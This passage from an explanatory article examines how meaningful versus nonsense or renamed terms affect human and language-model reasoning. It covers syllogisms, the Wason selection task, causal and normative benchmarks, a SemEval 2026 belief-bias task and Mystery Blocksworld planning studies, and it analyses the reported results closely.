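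An older explanation was that people misread the premises, for example by taking "All A are B" to mean that all B are A. Evans and colleagues ruled this out by using only premises with "no" and "some", which stay true when the two terms change places.

### What a neutral condition adds

The difference between 92% and 46% shows that belief affected the students' judgement of valid arguments, but not how. They may have accepted believable conclusions without much thought, or rejected unbelievable ones too readily. Nonsense terms provide a baseline because nobody has beliefs about tazzles. If students accepted 90% of valid nonsense arguments, disbelief would explain most of the difference.

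The baseline is easy to misread, though. Here is what four imaginary solvers would score if half the arguments were valid:

| Way of answering | Belief agrees with logic | Belief conflicts with logic | Nonsense terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by belief, guesses if there is none | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "valid" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Looks up the form in a list | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Derives the conclusion from the premises | 100% | 100% | 100% |

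The first solver averages 50% on real words and 50% on nonsense, so its substitution gap is zero even though meaning decided every answer it gave about real things. An experimenter would notice this only by separating the items where belief helps from those where it hurts. The second solver scores the same on every kind of item without reasoning. Scores therefore need to be well above chance, and the real items need to be split in this way, before similar accuracy on real and nonsense terms is good evidence that meaning did not decide the answers.

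Even then, the last two rows are identical, so no choice of words can distinguish a solver that applies a rule from one that recognises one of the 256 forms.

### Language models and people on the same problems

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues applied this design to language models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), which included nonsense versions of all three of their tasks. The first version had no human participants. The researchers added 985 from the UK in 2023, and PNAS Nexus published the study in 2024 as *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*.

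The models were Google's Chinchilla, PaLM 2 in two sizes (M and L) and Flan-PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They could not write out any reasoning, because the researchers only compared the probabilities each model assigned to the permitted answers. All the problems were new, since the classic ones are widely available online. The researchers also checked that the nonsense statements were neutral in believability, and people found them less believable than the true statements and more believable than the false ones.

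The easiest task was to complete a comparison, such as whether puddles are smaller or bigger than seas if seas are bigger than puddles. The unbelievable version starts from seas being smaller than puddles, and the nonsense version is about "vuffs" and "feps". People and models were nearly always right, and the content made little difference. After adjusting for how well people did on each item, the models scored 2.4 points lower on nonsense comparisons than on believable ones and 2.9 points lower on unbelievable ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. However, success premise 3 fails here, because in each version the right answer is whichever of "bigger" and "smaller" the first clause did not use.

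The second task was to judge syllogisms, where belief bias was strong. The published regression results imply these accuracies for three of the models:

| Model | Belief agrees with logic | Belief conflicts with logic |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

PaLM 2-M's results are close to those of the students tested in 1983. With nonsense terms, people and models leaned slightly towards answering "valid". The PaLM models could still tell valid arguments from invalid ones fairly well, but Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 strongly tended to call every nonsense argument valid. A model that always did so would score 50%, which for Chinchilla lies between its two scores on real terms. That score would look like moderate reasoning ability without the influence of belief, even though it came mostly from answering "valid" by default.

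The third task was the Wason selection task, in which people choose the cards they must turn over to check a rule. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choices are D and 7, since only a D paired with something other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D, but many choose 3 instead of 7. They do much better with a familiar social rule, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol.

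Lampinen and colleagues wrote 12 realistic rules (skydiving clients must have a parachute), 12 arbitrary ones (a card with a plural word must have a positive emotion) and 12 in nonsense words ("If the cards have less gluff, then they have more caft"). Each question required choosing exactly two of four cards, which allows six possible pairs, so a random guess is right one time in six.

People did no better than chance overall. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did better, and only on realistic rules. The regression for this group implies an accuracy of about 38% on a typical realistic rule and 16% on an arbitrary one. The models were generally more accurate than people. They also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, although for two of the five models the advantage was only marginally significant.

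Some models did better on the nonsense rules than on the arbitrary ones, and the PaLM 2 models sometimes did about as well as on the realistic ones. However, the nonsense and arbitrary rules also differ in how the cards match them. To apply the arbitrary rule, a solver has to see that "crises" is plural and that happiness is a positive emotion, while a card that says "less gluff" repeats the wording of the nonsense rule. The researchers point out this difference, but they also found that Chinchilla could match cards to the parts of a rule about equally well in all conditions, so this difference may not have mattered much for that model.

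Accuracy on nonsense items also depended partly on the scoring method, although the direction of the content effects mostly stayed the same. The main results correct for how probable each answer is without the question. Without this correction, the larger PaLM 2 got over 75% on every kind of Wason rule, including the nonsense ones, but several models called every syllogism valid.

### Causes, duties and certainties

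Beliefs can interfere even more with causal questions, because they can supply the causes as well as the conclusion. In 2023, Jin and colleagues introduced CLadder, a benchmark of about 10,000 causal questions, including some nonsense versions. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) explains that they started from causal graphs, diagrams of what affects what. They used a program to compute the correct answers, then put the problems into ordinary language. The questions are about what tends to occur together, what an intervention would change, and what would have happened under other circumstances.

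An invented example shows how a nonsense question of this kind can have a definite answer. Half of all creatures are florps. Being a florp affects whether a creature drings and whether it tazzes, and dringing also affects tazzing. Of the florps, 90% dring, compared with 10% of other creatures. These are the shares that tazz:

| | Creatures that dring | Creatures that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Florps | 80% | 90% |
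| Others | 20% | 30% |

Tazzing is more common among creatures that dring, at 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74%, than among the rest, at 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 30 = 36%, but only because most creatures that dring are florps. Dringing actually makes tazzing less likely, since 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50% of creatures would tazz if all of them had to dring, and 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60% would if none did.

If the florps were severely ill patients, dringing were taking a medicine and tazzing were dying, a model could get the last answer right just by knowing that medicine usually helps. The nonsense version rules this out, but the model may still know the calculation from a statistics textbook. Jin and colleagues found that CLadder was very difficult for the models they tested, and they proposed a prompt, CausalCoT, to guide a model's written reasoning.

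Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, included nonsense items in a benchmark about two other kinds of reasoning. Normative reasoning is about what someone must or may do, and epistemic reasoning is about what is certain or possible. One nonsense premise is "It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet", from which it follows that one may refrain from doing so. (A flibbertigibbet is a chatterbox, but the word is not a verb.)

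The researchers tested five models on single-premise inferences and on syllogisms. These are the results for the normative items, without solved examples or written reasoning:

| Model | Single premise: believable | Unbelievable | Nonsense | Syllogisms: believable | Unbelievable | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 79.1% | 81.4% | 75.0% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 72.3% | 87.3% | 83.1% | 78.8% | 73.1% |
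| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0% | 72.7% | 60.0% | 60.6% | 66.9% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5% | 76.4% | 75.0% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| Phi-4 | 75.9% | 88.0% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 68.8% | 78.8% |

Nonsense syllogisms were harder than believable ones for all five models, though by less than a point for two of them. On the single-premise inferences, nonsense was harder for every model except Phi-4.

The exception is probably a misprint. The other rows fit a set of 200 believable, 220 unbelievable and 220 nonsense items. Phi-4 cannot have got 88.0% of 220 items right, because that would be 193.6 items. But 88.0% of 200 is 176, and 75.9% of 220 is 167, so the two figures seem to be swapped. If so, believable items were the easiest for Phi-4 too.

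If nonsense words only removed the influence of belief, scores on nonsense items should fall between scores on believable and unbelievable items. GPT-4o's scores follow this pattern on the single-premise items but not on the syllogisms, where the nonsense items were the hardest. With about 160 syllogisms of each type, that could be chance. Llama 3.1 8B, however, scored 26 points lower on nonsense syllogisms than on unbelievable ones and did worse than random guessing. Something about the invented words must have made the items harder for this small model, so the words did more than remove the influence of belief.

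The category averages also mix items where belief helps with items where it hurts, as with the imaginary solver that goes by belief. An item counts as "believable" if its sentences agree with common sense, even when common sense points to the wrong answer. This happens because half the syllogisms are invalid, and a believable conclusion in an invalid syllogism is misleading.

Ozeki and colleagues found content effects in epistemic reasoning too. Some errors came more from the words that express the logic than from the content. From the premise that people must look after their health, GPT-4o did not conclude that they can choose to do so, because it interpreted "can choose to" as meaning "optional". Replacing the words about health with an invented verb would not remove that ambiguity.

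### Validity and plausibility inside a model

All of these experiments compare answers. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, also looked at what happens inside the models. They used 1,280 syllogisms with true ("plausible") or false ("implausible") conclusions, and no nonsense terms. Their measure of the content effect is the average advantage that a model gets when belief supports the right answer:

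CE = ½ [(*A*<sub>valid, plausible</sub> − *A*<sub>valid, implausible</sub>) + (*A*<sub>invalid, implausible</sub> − *A*<sub>invalid, plausible</sub>)]

Here *A* is the accuracy on each type of argument. A model that went entirely by belief would have a CE of 1, and a model that ignored belief would have a CE of 0. For the students of 1983 it comes to 0.65. These are the results for two of the ten models:

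| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 90.8% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.213 |
| Content effect when the model reasons in writing | 0.096 | 0.014 |

Both models showed belief bias when they answered directly. Belief affected the students most on invalid arguments, while the models, especially Qwen3-14B, had more trouble with valid arguments with false conclusions. Written reasoning removed most of the effect.

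The researchers recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, just before each answer. They averaged it separately over the arguments the model called valid and those it called invalid, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction for validity in the space of possible activity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, from a separate task in which the model judged single statements true or false.

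In the later layers, adding or subtracting the validity direction reversed nearly all of the model's judgements about validity. The plausibility direction did the same for judgements about truth. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The similarity between validity and two control concepts ranged from −0.17 to 0.13.

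Some of this similarity may be a result of the bias rather than its cause. The researchers sorted the arguments by the model's answers, not by the correct ones, and a biased model calls more arguments valid when their conclusions are plausible. But the directions stayed similar when the models reasoned in writing, where the bias was small, so this can't be the whole explanation. More directly, adding the plausibility direction could turn a judgement of "invalid" into "valid", and models with more similar directions tended to have larger content effects. Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias and improved accuracy with a vector that separates the two concepts.

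### A competition to remove the content effect

SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing, included a task on belief bias in 2026. Task 11 asked for systems that judge syllogisms by their form alone. One part was in English, another covered 12 languages, and two more added irrelevant premises. The arguments were plausible or implausible, and the task had no condition with nonsense terms.

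The organisers' "total content effect" averages two differences in accuracy. The first is between plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity. The second is between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility, which does not really measure the effect of belief. A system that leans towards answering "invalid" whatever the argument is about does badly on the second.

The size of a content effect can depend heavily on how it is measured. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes a component in which a language model translates each argument into logic and a program called Z3 checks it. On its own, this component correctly judged 50.5% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 53.9% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 98.0% and 97.2%. Believability made little difference to accuracy, but the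 total content effect was 26.28 out of 100. The measure used by Bertolazzi and colleagues would give about −0.02 for the same results.

The ranking combined accuracy (in per cent) with this total content effect:

Score = Accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

Muhamad and colleagues' letters-and-lookup system made no mistakes on the English syllogisms, so it had no content effect and scored 100. It also scored 100 on the multilingual syllogisms. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, reported a perfect score with a similar lookup. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model on arguments that used placeholders for real things. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, combined a small model with a theorem prover.

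| System (English syllogisms) | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and lookup (Muhamad and colleagues) | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone (Muhamad and colleagues) | 98.43% | 2.13 | 45.74 |
| Model trained on placeholders (Li and colleagues) | 96.34% | 2.15 | 44.86 |
| Small model and prover (Kartáč and colleagues) | 95.29% | 3.21 | 39.08 |

Gemini 3 Flash made only a handful of mistakes but got less than half the top score. Kartáč and colleagues show that this is mostly an effect of the formula. Suppose that a model has the same true accuracy *a* on all four types of argument, with *N* items of each type. Its measured accuracies will still differ by chance. The difference between two of them has a variance of 2*a*(1 − *a*)/*N*, and the measure ignores whether a difference is positive or negative, so chance differences do not cancel out. The expected content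 effect of this unbiased model is about

200 √(*a*(1 − *a*)/(π*N*)).

The English test had 191 items, or about 48 of each type. An unbiased model with 98% accuracy would therefore have an expected content effect of about 2.3, enough to bring its score below 50. At Gemini's accuracy, the expected content effect is 2.0, close to the 2.13 that Muhamad and colleagues measured. They attribute two of Gemini's errors to plausible conclusions, but its total content effect is no evidence of bias. Only four of the systems submitted for this part had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce.

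Strong models show little belief bias on short syllogisms, at least compared with 2023 models. The perfect scores are weaker evidence of reasoning, because the lookup is a working version of the third imaginary solver.

Reading the sentences remained difficult. In the system that Akinfaderin and Diallo built, Z3 acts as a tiebreaker when five language-model classifiers split three to two. It wrongly overruled the majority 11 times, each time rejecting a valid argument because a model had misread a sentence. One premise was "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass, but the model took it to mean that none are. Nonsense terms would not have prevented this mistake, because it came from "no" and "not", which nonsense-word items leave in place.

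## Planning problems with renamed actions and objects

A solver can judge a syllogism by looking up its form in a list of valid forms, but no such list exists for planning problems. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, and each action changes which actions are possible next. A program can determine whether a proposed plan is correct by carrying it out step by step. One of the best-known drop arguments about language models also comes from planning, where the scores of early models fell almost to zero when researchers renamed the actions.

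### One problem in three vocabularies

Blocksworld is a toy problem long used in planning research. A hand moves blocks on a table, one at a time, and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) turned it into a test for language models, with 600 problems of three to five blocks. They also published renamed versions, known as Mystery Blocksworld, one using deceptive names and another using random strings.

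Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, print the same small problem in all three forms. Red, orange and yellow blocks are on the table, a blue block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on blue. These are the most important facts and the shortest plan:

| | Plain words | Deceptive renaming | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue is on orange | Object b craves object c | b6e9q4r60gagvdcn object_1 object_2 |
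| Start | Nothing is on blue | Province object b | tv30k33pzoulq16w object_1 |
| Start | Orange is on the table | Planet object c | af9tse23ljclsqad object_2 |
| Start | The hand is empty | Harmony | cql4o62p1yeke3ok |
| Goal | Orange is on blue | Object c craves object b | b6e9q4r60gagvdcn object_2 object_1 |
| Step 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast object b from object c | wio5amhq7814n006 object_1 object_2 |
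| Step 2 | Put down blue | Succumb object b | kip9uw781pv62umn object_1 |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange | Attack object c | u64y1a9apusmslxb object_2 |
| Step 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome object c from object b | j4gv801gnu2it0yj object_2 object_1 |

A reader who has never heard of blocks can still find the deceptive plan, because the item states what each action requires and what it changes. Only "overcome" creates a craving. Overcoming c from b requires c to be in pain and b to be a province. Attacking c puts it in pain, but c must first be a province, which it is not at the start. Feasting b from c makes c a province, but it also ends the harmony and puts b in pain. The action "succumb object b" then restores the harmony and ends b's pain.

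For planning problems one can prove that renaming preserves the structure. Let *F* be the set of facts that are true now. Each action has a set of facts that it requires (*pre*), a set that it makes true (*add*) and a set that it makes false (*del*). The action is possible if *pre* ⊆ *F*, and it leads to the new set of facts

*F*′ = (*F* \ *del*) ∪ *add*.

Let *s* rename the facts so that no two of them get the same name. Then *pre* ⊆ *F* exactly when *s*(*pre*) ⊆ *s*(*F*), and

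*s*(*F*′) = (*s*(*F*) \ *s*(*del*)) ∪ *s*(*add*).

So each step works under the new names exactly when it works under the old ones, and the renamed plan reaches the renamed goal. This establishes drop premise 1, as long as the item's text describes the renamed problem correctly.

### GPT-4 in 2023

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) made the first large comparison in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 the 600 problems under several kinds of prompt, some in English and others in PDDL, the formal notation that planning programs read. A program checked every plan. The table shows how many problems GPT-4 solved.

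| Prompt | Plain | Deceptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no solved example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, one solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, one example that tracks the situation step by step | 214 | 54 | not reported |
| PDDL, no solved example | 106 | 3 | not reported |
| PDDL, one solved example | 75 | 17 | not reported |

Without an example, GPT-4 went from 35% of the plain problems to almost none of the disguised ones. InstructGPT-3, an older model, had less far to fall. With one solved example it managed 41 plain problems and 14 deceptive ones. (The PlanBench paper prints 14 of 600 as 0.23%, but it is 2.3%.)

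Valmeekam and colleagues concluded from the drop in performance on renamed problems that any success the models had on plain problems probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning "should be robust to name change".

However, the English prompts differ in more than their names. The plain prompt explains that a block is clear if nothing is on top of it, while the deceptive prompt lists provinces and planets among its "facts" without explaining any of them. The renaming may therefore not account for the whole drop in GPT-4's English results. The PDDL comparison is safer because the names should be the only difference, and there GPT-4 still fell from 106 to 3.

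The 26 successes with a solved example are also weak evidence of planning. PlanBench prints one deceptive prompt in full, and its solved example is the four-step plan from the table above. The correct answer to the problem that follows is "feast, succumb, attack, overcome" again, with different objects, so a solver could copy the four verbs and change only the letters. Some of GPT-4's gain from an example may have come from this kind of copying.

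Another result from the 2023 study supports the view that GPT-4's ability depended on the names. Researchers fed GPT-4's plans to a program that repairs faulty plans. The program needed an average of 15.8 search steps when it started from nothing, 8.9 when it started from GPT-4's plans for the problems with ordinary names, and 16.1 when it started from the plans for the renamed problems. These last plans were therefore not close to correct, and starting from them was no better than starting with no plan.

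The researchers also took 50 problems of each kind that GPT-4 had failed and told it what was wrong with its plan, up to 15 times. It eventually solved 41 of the plain problems but only 5 of the deceptive ones.

For the third result, from the 2024 study, Valmeekam and colleagues added a key to the prompt explaining that "harmony" means an empty hand, "attack" means picking up a block, and so on. GPT-4's score rose to just 10%. If GPT-4 had been failing only because it could not make sense of the names, the key should have brought its score close to its score on the problems with ordinary names.

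The results are strong evidence that GPT-4 could not plan without familiar names, but they do not by themselves show that it failed to reason about plain blocks. A model might work through the steps properly with familiar names and lose track with unfamiliar ones, as InstructGPT did with the wumpuses. Better evidence for pattern matching on the plain problems comes from the PlanBench paper, where Valmeekam and colleagues noted that GPT-4 did not reliably do better when the shortest plan was shorter. A solver that works step by step should find short plans easier.

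### The first reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Valmeekam and colleagues tested them within a week, and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added further tests. The prompts in this table contain no solved examples, and the figures are again problems solved out of 600.

| Model | Plain | Deceptive | Random |
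|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 | 21 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

o1-preview scored 97.8% on the plain problems, 52.8% on the deceptive ones and 37.3% on the random ones. In Logistics, a second set of problems about moving packages by truck and plane, its score fell from 94% to 52% with random strings.

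The researchers added the random version because the deceptive vocabulary had been public since 2022 and might have been in o1's training data. The score fell another 15.5 points. Earlier exposure to the deceptive vocabulary could explain the drop, but so could the prompt format, which they changed at the same time, or the random strings, which are harder to keep apart than real words.

According to Valmeekam and colleagues, the older models' poor scores on disguised problems reflect "their essentially approximate retrieval nature", whereas o1 looks more like an approximate reasoner. Yet o1-preview had a larger substitution gap than GPT-4 on deceptive problems, at 45.0 percentage points compared with 34.8, and its gap rose to 60.5 with random strings. Its gap is larger mainly because it scored higher on the undisguised problems, so the difference does not show that o1-preview relies more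 on memory.

o1-preview stands out for its score on the disguised problems, which the success argument is about. A model that solves 224 problems in random strings has some way of finding plans that does not depend on knowing the words. Its explanations are not reliable, though. In the printed answer to the small problem, o1-preview begins with the correct action in random strings but explains that this action "reverses the relationship" between the two objects, when it only removes the relationship. OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden, so it is unclear whether o1-preview misunderstood the action or just described it badly.

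Longer plans reduced accuracy even more than new names did. On 110 plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%. Renaming also made it more likely to declare solvable problems impossible. It did this for 11.5% of the solvable random-string problems when given one solved example, but never for the plain ones.

### When the false names mean something

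Deceptive renaming replaces the original meanings with new ones, which can affect results in ways that have little to do with planning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 143 of the 600 plain problems without an example, but Valmeekam and colleagues have no score for it on the deceptive ones because it refused to produce any output. The error message they reproduce gives safety as the reason and rates the probability of dangerous content as medium. A filter had evidently reacted to the mentions of attacking, succumbing and pain in a prompt about stacking blocks. If the researchers had counted the refusals as wrong answers, the result would have looked the same as Claude 3 Opus's failure to solve any of the deceptive problems.

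The deceptive names seem to have done less harm than one might expect. With one solved example, GPT-4 solved 26 problems with deceptive names and 12 with random ones, and o1-preview also did better with the deceptive names. A wrong but readable name was apparently easier to work with than a string of 16 characters, although the change of format complicates the comparison for o1-preview.

Ordinary names can also mislead. In an unsolvable problem with ordinary names, o1-preview claimed that block a was on block c because a was on b and b was on c. Everyday English allows this use of "on", but the problem defined "on" as direct contact. A random string in place of "on" would not have suggested the everyday meaning.

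### Harder problems and stronger models

The PlanBench problems are small and have been public for years. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include Blocksworld; Sokoban, in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid; Miconic, in which a lift takes passengers to their floors; and Childsnack, in which someone makes sandwiches for children with and without allergies. The largest Blocksworld problem has 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

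Each model got the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and could not use tools. A validation program checked the plans, and valid plans of any length counted as correct. For the disguised version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, objects and properties with random strings.

They also ran three classical planners, programs that search systematically through sequences of actions for a plan and are unaffected by renaming. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem. LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204 problems. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234.

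| Model | Plain | Random strings | Substitution gap | Share of solved problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 points | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 8.3 points | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 points | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 5.3 points | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 points | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 points | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 points | – |

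Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners on the plain problems and came within three problems of the best planner on the renamed ones. These results alone refute any general claim that language models can plan only when they recognise the words.

The table also shows that the gap means little without the underlying scores. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have nearly the same gap, but GPT-4.1 lost its entire score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about an eighth of its score. GPT-3.5 has no gap because it solved no problems in either version.

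Chance may account for much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 problems, or 3.9 percentage points. Two independent samples of 360 problems would typically differ by about 3.5 points. Using the same problems twice makes the comparison more precise, but some luck remains because each problem was attempted only once. In some domains, the models did better with random strings. Gemini 3 Pro went from 35 to 39 solved problems in Blocksworld, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 31 to 41 in Spanner, which is about collecting spanners to tighten nuts.

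Even where the score barely changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Random strings take up more tokens than words, so some of the extra length may come from repeating the new names. In any case, a model that runs out of tokens fails for a reason other than the difficulty of the plan, which counts against drop premise 2.

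### The domains that Gemini recognised

Replacing the names in a planning problem with random strings leaves its structure intact. From Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning, Corrêa and colleagues found that the model often worked out which domain it was dealing with. For example, it concluded that a problem was Sokoban because it had a grid and objects to push. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile (robots painting a floor), Sokoban and Transport (vehicles delivering packages), but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Similarly, language models can recover ordinary prose after its words have been replaced with nonsense.

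A model that recognises the domain can recall a method, though not the plan itself, because the problems are new. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. This well-known strategy is wasteful but produces valid plans. It moves each block at most twice, at two actions per move, so even 477 blocks take fewer than 4 × 477 = 1,908 actions. A model that remembers the strategy is partly relying on recall, and has much less to work out than one seeing the rules for the first time.

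If Gemini's success depended on recognition, it should have done much worse in the four domains it did not recognise. The published results allow a direct comparison:

| Recognised domain | Plain | Random | | Unrecognised domain | Plain | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | | Childsnack | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 25 | 18 | | Miconic | 36 | 35 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 14 | | Rovers | 16 | 15 |
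| Transport | 30 | 34 | | Spanner | 45 | 44 |
| **Total** | **104** | **97** | | **Total** | **141** | **134** |

Gemini lost a net seven problems in each group. Corrêa and colleagues infer from the small losses in the unrecognised domains that its ability is more than domain recall. This seems right, because Gemini solved 134 of 180 problems in those domains without any sign in its reasoning that it knew what they were about.

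The equal losses do not show that recognition was useless in the other four domains. The seven in the recognised group are the result of a loss of seven in Floortile, smaller losses in Blocksworld and Sokoban, and a gain of four in Transport. More importantly, the two groups may not be equally sensitive to renaming. The same split for other models suggests that they are not:

| Model | Domains Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised | Lost | Other four domains | Lost |
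|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 6.7% | 141 → 134 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 | 13.3% | 128 → 112 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 41.1% | 132 → 109 | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 76.0% | 107 → 81 | 24.3% |

Random strings reduced the performance of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 far more in the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised than in the others. Perhaps models rely more on familiarity in these domains, and Gemini made up for the missing names by working out what the problem was. Or these domains may simply be harder, and weaker models may lose more on hard problems when any difficulty is added. Corrêa and colleagues report checking recognition only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 failed to recognise the same domains.

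The unrecognised domains are also an imperfect control. All eight come from a public competition, and a model may draw on something familiar without naming it in its reasoning. A stronger test would use invented rules with no counterpart in any published domain, instead of renaming existing ones.

### Renaming some of the names

The experiments so far compare problems that keep all the original names with problems that replace them all. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names gradually. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, on 40 Blocksworld problems with known shortest plans. Each problem came in five versions, with an increasing share of meaningless names for actions and properties.

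| Share of names replaced | Valid plans | Out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 27 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 25 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 19 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 15 |
| 100% | 40.0% | 16 |

The model never refused or declared a problem impossible. It produced more badly formed actions and more actions that could not be taken at that point in the plan. Because the problems were the same in all five versions, Debnath and colleagues attribute the entire drop to how easily the model could interpret the names.

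Forty problems are too few to establish the shape of the decline, though it looks gradual. The 95% confidence interval is 52.0% to 79.9% with the original names and 26.3% to 55.4% with all of them replaced, so even these two intervals overlap slightly. The differences among the last three scores could easily be due to chance.

A second test in the same study shows why it matters to use the same problems in plain and disguised form. On two separately generated sets of 40 problems, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% of the plain problems and 35% of the disguised ones. Debnath and colleagues say they cannot explain this. From these figures alone, one would have concluded that the disguise made no difference to the model.

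The renaming was also incomplete. The fully renamed prompt that Debnath and colleagues print uses names such as "pred7" and "act1", but it still begins with the comment "Blocks planning domain" and calls the domain "mystery-blocks". Qwen did not have to recognise Blocksworld from its structure, because these labels identified it. The 40% may be higher than it would have been with complete renaming, in which case the effect of removing the names is larger than the measured 27.5 points.

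### A planner that could not leave Blocksworld

Recognising a disguised problem can also hurt performance. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) trained Qwen2-7B, a small model, on 4,000 planning problems with correct plans from each of eight domains. The model scored 98.5% on new Blocksworld problems of the same length, slightly more than o1-preview had on PlanBench, but only 13.5% on longer ones. It scored 0% on Blocksworld and Logistics problems with deceptive names, and none of its plans for them were executable.

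The wrong answers are more informative than the score. When the prompt described objects that crave one another, the model ignored the actions it was given and wrote ordinary Blocksworld moves, such as "put down object 1", though no object had that name. It did this even when the researchers supplied the correct first step. The moves often made sense for some Blocksworld problem, but not for the one in the prompt. Huang and colleagues offer an optimistic interpretation, suggesting that the model had connected the disguised problem with the original, then answered from its training and disregarded the names it was supposed to use.

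This result is among the clearest signs in these experiments that the model learned the form of plans without learning to plan in general. But the model also produced no valid plans in Hanoi and Storage, two domains described in ordinary words that it had not trained on. Part of its zero on disguised problems may therefore reflect an inability to handle any unfamiliar set of actions, not just the renaming.

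The disguised prompt that Huang and colleagues print also contains a mistake. In the plain version, a block is clear if it has no other blocks on top of it. Since "is on" becomes "craves" and "clear" becomes "province", an object in the disguised version should be a province if no other object craves it. The printed definition is instead that an object is a province if it "does not crave any other object", which reverses the relation.

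In the printed problem, object b craves object a, and the goal is for a to crave b. Under the mistaken rule, a counts as a province from the start, so a careful reader could attack a and then overcome it from b. In blocks terms, this pulls the bottom block out from under the top one. The checker would reject this plan, even though it follows from the text. The mistake can hardly have caused the score of zero, since the model was not using the disguised actions. But it breaks drop premise 1 for any solver that reads the rules, and it shows that a renaming that is safe in formal notation can easily go wrong in English.

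### Is indifference to names a fair standard?

Classical planners are an obvious model for the argument that reasoning should still work when names change. Valmeekam and colleagues explain that Drew McDermott introduced disguised domains at the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the competing planners were general. A planner with built-in tricks for moving blocks would fail once it could no longer tell from the names that it was dealing with blocks.

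Renaming the actions and objects in a planning problem is an excellent test of whether a solver relies on their names, and there is a case for applying it to language models. Whether a plan works depends only on what the actions require and change. A solver that fully understands the rules does not logically need the names, so one that fails without them must have been getting something from them that the rules do not provide.

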